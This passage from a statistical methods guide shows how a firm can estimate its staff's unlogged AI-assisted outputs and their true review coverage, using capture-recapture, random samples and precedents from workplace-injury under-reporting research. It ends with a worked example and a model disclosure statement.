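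## Combining the sources into an estimate of the hidden share

The example firm can now estimate its unlogged outputs in several ways. If staff admit to only half of them, a survey points to about 500 a month. The detector's results on a random sample point to 770 to 1,230, and honest interviews about the same sample to 820 to 1,180. To get from such results to a range it can publish, the firm can work in this order:

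1. Fix the month and the unit of work.
2. Estimate the number of unlogged outputs by at least two routes.
3. Find out what share of them a colleague reviewed.
4. Calculate true coverage at both ends of the range, and publish the result beside reported coverage.

Every source has to count the same thing. If the log lists finished reports and another source lists drafts, the firm can't match them. The firm should also set a closing date for the log, say a week after the month ends, so that late entries don't change the number of unlogged outputs after the firm has estimated it.

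The two sources should go wrong for different reasons. A staff survey and chat histories volunteered by staff both depend on people's willingness to disclose their AI use, so they probably miss the same people, and agreement between them would be weak evidence. Agreement between a survey and an AI detector is better evidence because the detector doesn't depend on disclosure.

### How two lists give a total

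*Capture-recapture* comes partly from wildlife biology. A biologist catches some of the fish in a lake, marks them, releases them and later catches a second batch. If a third of the second batch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for any two incomplete lists:

Total = list 1 × list 2 ÷ overlap

The example firm's log, which is the first list, contains 2,000 AI outputs. Suppose an outside organisation asks staff to share their chat histories, matches the chats with finished work and finds 900 AI outputs, 600 of which are also in the log. These 900 outputs form the second list, which therefore contains 30% of the logged outputs. If it also contains 30% of the unlogged outputs, then 900 is 30% of the total, which must be 3,000.

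| | In the chat histories | Not in the chat histories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Unlogged | 300 | 700 (estimated) | 1,000 (estimated) |
| Total | 900 | 2,100 (estimated) | 3,000 (estimated) |

The firm has seen 2,300 of these outputs and infers the other 700. This assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that logged and unlogged outputs are equally likely to appear in the chat histories.

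The estimate is too low if the same people are missing from both lists. An employee who hides her AI use doesn't log it, and she is unlikely to hand over her chat history. Suppose such employees made 500 of the 1,000 unlogged outputs. The chat histories then contain 30% of the other 500, or 150, so the second list has 750 outputs and the formula gives 2,000 × 750 ÷ 600 = 2,500. The firm would count only half of its unlogged outputs and couldn't detect the mistake from the two lists.

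The estimated total is too high if the lists cover different kinds of use. Suppose the log records only work done with the approved assistant, and the second list contains only work done with personal chatbot accounts. Only the few pieces for which someone used both would then appear on both lists. If the second list has 300 outputs and 50 are in the log, the formula gives 12,000 AI outputs, although the firm finished only 10,000 pieces of work. An overlap of 100 would give 6,000, which is also wrong but harder to notice because it is below the firm's total output.

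Matching errors can have the same effect. If a report has one title in the log and another in the chat history, the firm may count it as two outputs. Missing 60 of the 600 matches would raise the estimated total from 3,000 to 3,333 and the estimated number of unlogged outputs by a third.

Differences between departments can also distort the total. Suppose two departments make 1,500 AI outputs each. The first logs 90% of them and the chat histories contain 40%, while the second logs 43% and the histories contain 20%. The formula gives the right total for each department, but applied to the whole firm it gives about 2,700 instead of 3,000, because the department that logs more of its outputs also has more of them in the chat histories. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, notes that two lists may be independent within each location but not overall. A firm with enough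 data should therefore estimate each department separately and add the results.

### Workplace injuries as a precedent

Researchers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many injuries are missing from American employers' records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bases an annual survey on employers' injury logs, while state workers' compensation systems record injuries for which workers receive benefits. Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, linked individual records from the two sources in six states. They counted only injuries that kept people off work for longer than the waiting period for benefits, which was three or seven days.

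In Minnesota, the survey accounted for 117,154 injuries and workers' compensation for 112,251, with 75,916 in both. The formula gives a total of about 173,200, including 19,700 injuries in neither source. Across the six states, Boden and Ozonoff estimated that workers' compensation had missed more than 180,000 injuries and the survey had missed almost 340,000, or about two in five. About 69,000 were missing from both.

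These estimates assume that the two sources are independent, which Boden and Ozonoff consider unlikely. In some workplaces the same person fills in the survey and files the compensation claims, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor rarely appears in either source. The strength of this dependence can't be calculated from two lists alone, so Boden and Ozonoff repeated the calculation for several assumed strengths. They expressed each as an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that an injury is on one list if it is on the other, divided by the odds if it is not. A ratio of 1 means independence. Raising the ratio from 1 to 5 increases the estimated number of injuries the survey missed from almost 340,000 to more than 610,000.

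The example firm can do the same with its log and chat histories by multiplying the 700 outputs on neither list by the odds ratio:

| Odds ratio | Outputs on neither list | Total AI outputs | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 350 | 2,650 | 25% |
| 1 | 700 | 3,000 | 33% |
| 3 | 2,100 | 4,400 | 55% |
| 5 | 3,500 | 5,800 | 66% |

These ratios are not extreme, since the ratio was about 2.4 in the earlier case where some staff were missed by both lists. Chance alone would move the total of 3,000 by only about 120 in either direction, so a firm that published only the statistical margin of error would make the result look far more certain than it is.

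Boden's later analysis of California, also titled *Capture-Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, found this pattern in real data. The statistical margin on the total number of injuries was about 1.3%. But the estimated share of injuries captured by the survey ranged from 42% to 49%, depending on how Boden classified companies and compensation cases, and fell to between 33% and 40% assuming an odds ratio of 3.

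Critics argued that the two sources were too different to compare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Examining the completeness of occupational injury and illness data* points out that its survey samples individual workplaces, whereas compensation records usually cover a whole firm. The rules also differ. An injury from preparing one's own lunch does not belong in the employer's injury log, but some states may pay compensation for it. If researchers don't exclude such cases, they will wrongly count them as missing from the log, and their estimated total will be too high.

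The Bureau of Labor Statistics also interviewed employers and found that some may use compensation rules to decide what to enter in their injury logs. This would cause an error in the other direction, making the two sources "too highly correlated" and the total too low. According to the bureau, estimates of the survey's undercount range from 20% to 70%, but other research concludes that the undercount is small.

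Two other critics, Oleinick and Zaidman, objected to counting compensation cases that involved lasting disability but no recorded benefits for time off work. Boden accepted that many of these cases may not have belonged in the survey. Leaving them out raised the survey's share in California by about five percentage points, to just under half. Oleinick and Zaidman also objected to relying on untested assumptions. Boden and Ozonoff (2010) replied in *Law, Behavior, and Research Design* that the critics' own calculation assumed that employers report all types of injury equally often. They argued that a study that cannot test its assumptions should show how its result changes under different ones. This reply is reasonable but leaves the size of the undercount uncertain.

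Surveys of workers offer a partial check. In Oregon, capture-recapture implied that workers' compensation recorded 77% of injuries if the lists were independent, while a population survey put the share at 61% in one year and 54% in another. Capture-recapture would also give 61% if the odds ratio between the lists were 5. But the survey included minor injuries, which people are probably less likely to claim for, so the match does not prove that the lists were that strongly dependent.

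Capture-recapture worked better for fatal injuries in Norway. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* found that estimates from two registers agreed with the number of deaths researchers identified in four registers. Few deaths at work are likely to escape every register, because they are hard to conceal. Undisclosed AI use is much easier to conceal, and in that respect is more like an injury that the worker never reports.

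### A random sample as the second list

A firm can make its two lists independent by drawing the second as a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that independence then holds by design, even if the first list is highly unrepresentative. The method comes from disease monitoring, where the first list might contain people who chose to be tested. The example firm's log similarly contains the outputs that staff chose to record.

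*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out four conditions for the random sample. Applied to a firm, they require it to draw the sample after the log closes, so that nobody logs a piece because it was picked. The firm must also be able to match the sample with the log, almost no one may refuse to take part, and the check must classify every piece correctly. A detector doesn't meet the last condition, so the firm has to correct for the detector's error rates. Interviews wouldn't meet it either if authors lied.

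*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) gives a formula for this design that is more precise than the usual one. It keeps everything on the first list and scales up only the new cases in the sample. If the example firm's sample of 800 from the 8,000 unlogged pieces contains 100 AI outputs, the result is:

Total = logged outputs + new outputs in sample ÷ share sampled = 2,000 + 100 ÷ 0.1 = 3,000

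The firm made the same calculation when it tested its finished work. A random sample doesn't depend on who volunteers, so a firm that has the resources for one should rely on it and use the chat histories only as a check.

### The range for the example firm

The detector's results imply 770 to 1,230 unlogged outputs. Adding the 2,000 logged ones gives a total of 2,770 to 3,230, so the hidden share is between 28% and 38%.

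The firm then needs r_U, the share of unlogged outputs that a colleague reviewed. About 80 of the detector's 94 flags were correct. Suppose the employees who produced these 80 pieces tell an outside interviewer that colleagues reviewed 24 of them, or 30%. If the same rate holds for all unlogged outputs, people reviewed 1,600 logged outputs and 231 unlogged ones at the low end of the range, which is 66% of 2,770. At the high end, they reviewed 1,600 logged outputs and 369 unlogged ones, which is 61% of 3,230.

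| What the firm assumes about unlogged outputs | True coverage |
|---|---|
| There are none (reported coverage) | 80% |
| Colleagues reviewed 30% of them | 61% to 66% |
| Colleagues reviewed 21% to 41% of them | 58% to 69% |
| Colleagues reviewed none of them, or incidental reviews do not count | 50% to 58% |
| Colleagues may have reviewed any share of them | 50% to 88% |

The 30% comes from only 80 pieces, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 21% to 41%, and the third row allows for this. The authors' answers also don't cover AI outputs that the detector missed, which colleagues may have reviewed more or less often than the ones it flagged.

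The low end of the range in the last row assumes that none of the 1,230 unlogged outputs were reviewed, and the high end assumes that all of them were. The range includes the reported 80%, so the firm cannot tell whether that figure is too high until it knows something about r_U. Interviews about the 80 flagged pieces, at 15 minutes each, would take about 20 hours and narrow the range from 38 points to 11. They are probably the best use of the firm's time once it has a sample.

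Uncertainty about the detector's error rates matters less here. It widened the range of unlogged outputs to 700–1,300, but at a 30% review rate this widens the range for true coverage only from 61%–66% to 60%–67%.

### When the routes disagree

The staff survey pointed to about 500 unlogged outputs and the detector to about 1,000. The firm should work out why the two estimates differ rather than average them, because the average, 750, is below the detector's range and well above what staff admitted to.

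A firm can first check whether its survey and its detector cover the same work. In a survey, staff can report using AI for code and spreadsheets, but a detector may be able to test only prose. The firm can then compare the two results for work that both cover, such as client reports.

If the difference remains, the survey's figure may be too low because people concealed their AI use, or the detector's may be too high because it flagged work that AI only tidied. Interviews with people whose work was flagged can help to show which. If most say that AI wrote a material part, the detector's figure is more credible. The survey's figure may be nearer the truth if most say that AI only corrected their grammar, although some of them may be playing down what it did.

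A firm that cannot decide between the two routes should publish a range that covers both. With 500 to 1,230 unlogged outputs, the hidden share is 20% to 38%. If colleagues reviewed 30% of the unlogged outputs, true coverage is 61% to 70%, well below the reported 80%.

The range also depends on how evenly hidden AI use is spread among staff. Suppose again that 300 of the firm's employees hide one output a month each and another 100 hide seven, which is less concentrated than among the Prolific workers. If the firm picks 100 employees at random and examines all 1,000 pieces they finished, its estimate of 1,000 unlogged outputs has a range of about 620 to 1,380, and the hidden share could be from 24% to 41%. If all 400 employees hid 2.5 outputs each, the range would narrow to about 770 to 1,230.

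Picking 1,000 pieces at random from the whole firm avoids most of this problem. Even with heavy concealers, the range is about 820 to 1,180 if the firm classifies every piece correctly. A firm that has to sample people, for example to examine their chat histories, needs a larger sample or has to publish a wider range. Heavy use can also make r_U unstable. If one team makes most of the unlogged outputs, the rate depends largely on whether that team's manager reads them, and it could change sharply when the manager leaves.

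Some groups may conceal more than others. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* estimated that 22.6% of injuries went unreported among people in precarious jobs, compared with 15% among those in standard employment. A firm with many temporary staff should include enough of their work in its sample.

### Repeating the estimate

A change in how people report something can look like a change in the thing itself. The Pump Handle (2007), a public health blog, describes a study by Friedman and Forst of a 2.4 million fall in reported workplace injuries and illnesses in the US. The study attributed 83% of the fall to new record-keeping rules.

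The opposite seems to have happened in Türkiye. *Asymmetric impact of the 2012 Occupational Health and Safety Law* (Ekimci Deniz, Töreyin and Akgün, 2026) found that reported injuries rose ninefold between 2007 and 2024, with a jump after a law expanded employers' duty to report them. The number of insured employees only doubled, and deaths from injuries rose by 82%. Because deaths are harder to leave out of the records, much of the increase in reported injuries probably came from better reporting rather than more dangerous work.

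A firm can avoid this confusion by drawing a new sample each time, and always before and after a change in its AI rules. It should keep the definitions, survey questions and sampling method the same. If the detector's maker releases a new version, the firm should measure the error rates again and rerun the earlier sample through the new version. Otherwise a better detector could make it look as if staff were concealing more AI use than before.

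When the firm required a colleague to review every logged output, reported coverage rose from 80% to 95%, while staff stopped logging 500 outputs. A new sample of 800 unlogged pieces would give an estimate of about 1,225 to 1,775 unlogged outputs, compared with 770 to 1,230 before the rule. If colleagues still reviewed 30% of these, true coverage would be 60% to 66%, almost the same as the earlier 61% to 66%. The firm could not tell whether coverage had risen or fallen slightly, but it would know that coverage had not risen by the reported 15 points.

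Whenever the firm publishes the coverage figure, it should also publish the hidden share and both review rates. Readers can then see that the rule increased review of the work staff still logged, but a larger hidden share cancelled the gain. The firm then needs to find out why staff log less.

### A model statement

The example firm could report its result before the new rule like this:

> In September, our staff finished 10,000 pieces of work and logged 2,000 of them as AI outputs, meaning that an AI tool contributed a material part. A second person reviewed 1,600 of the logged outputs, or 80%. From a random sample of 800 of the other 8,000 pieces, we estimate that staff left between 770 and 1,230 AI outputs unlogged, or 28% to 38% of all our AI outputs. Interviews with authors suggest that colleagues reviewed about 30% of the unlogged outputs, usually without knowing that AI had contributed,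 which would mean that people reviewed between 61% and 66% of all our AI outputs. The 30% comes from only 80 pieces, and if we assume nothing about the review of unlogged outputs, the result could be anywhere from 50% to 88%. These ranges allow for chance in the choice of the 800 pieces, but not for errors in our measurements of the detector's accuracy. A staff survey pointed to fewer unlogged outputs, about 500, but we relied on the sample because we think that some staff did not report all their AI use in the survey. We will repeat the estimate in March with the same definitions and methods.
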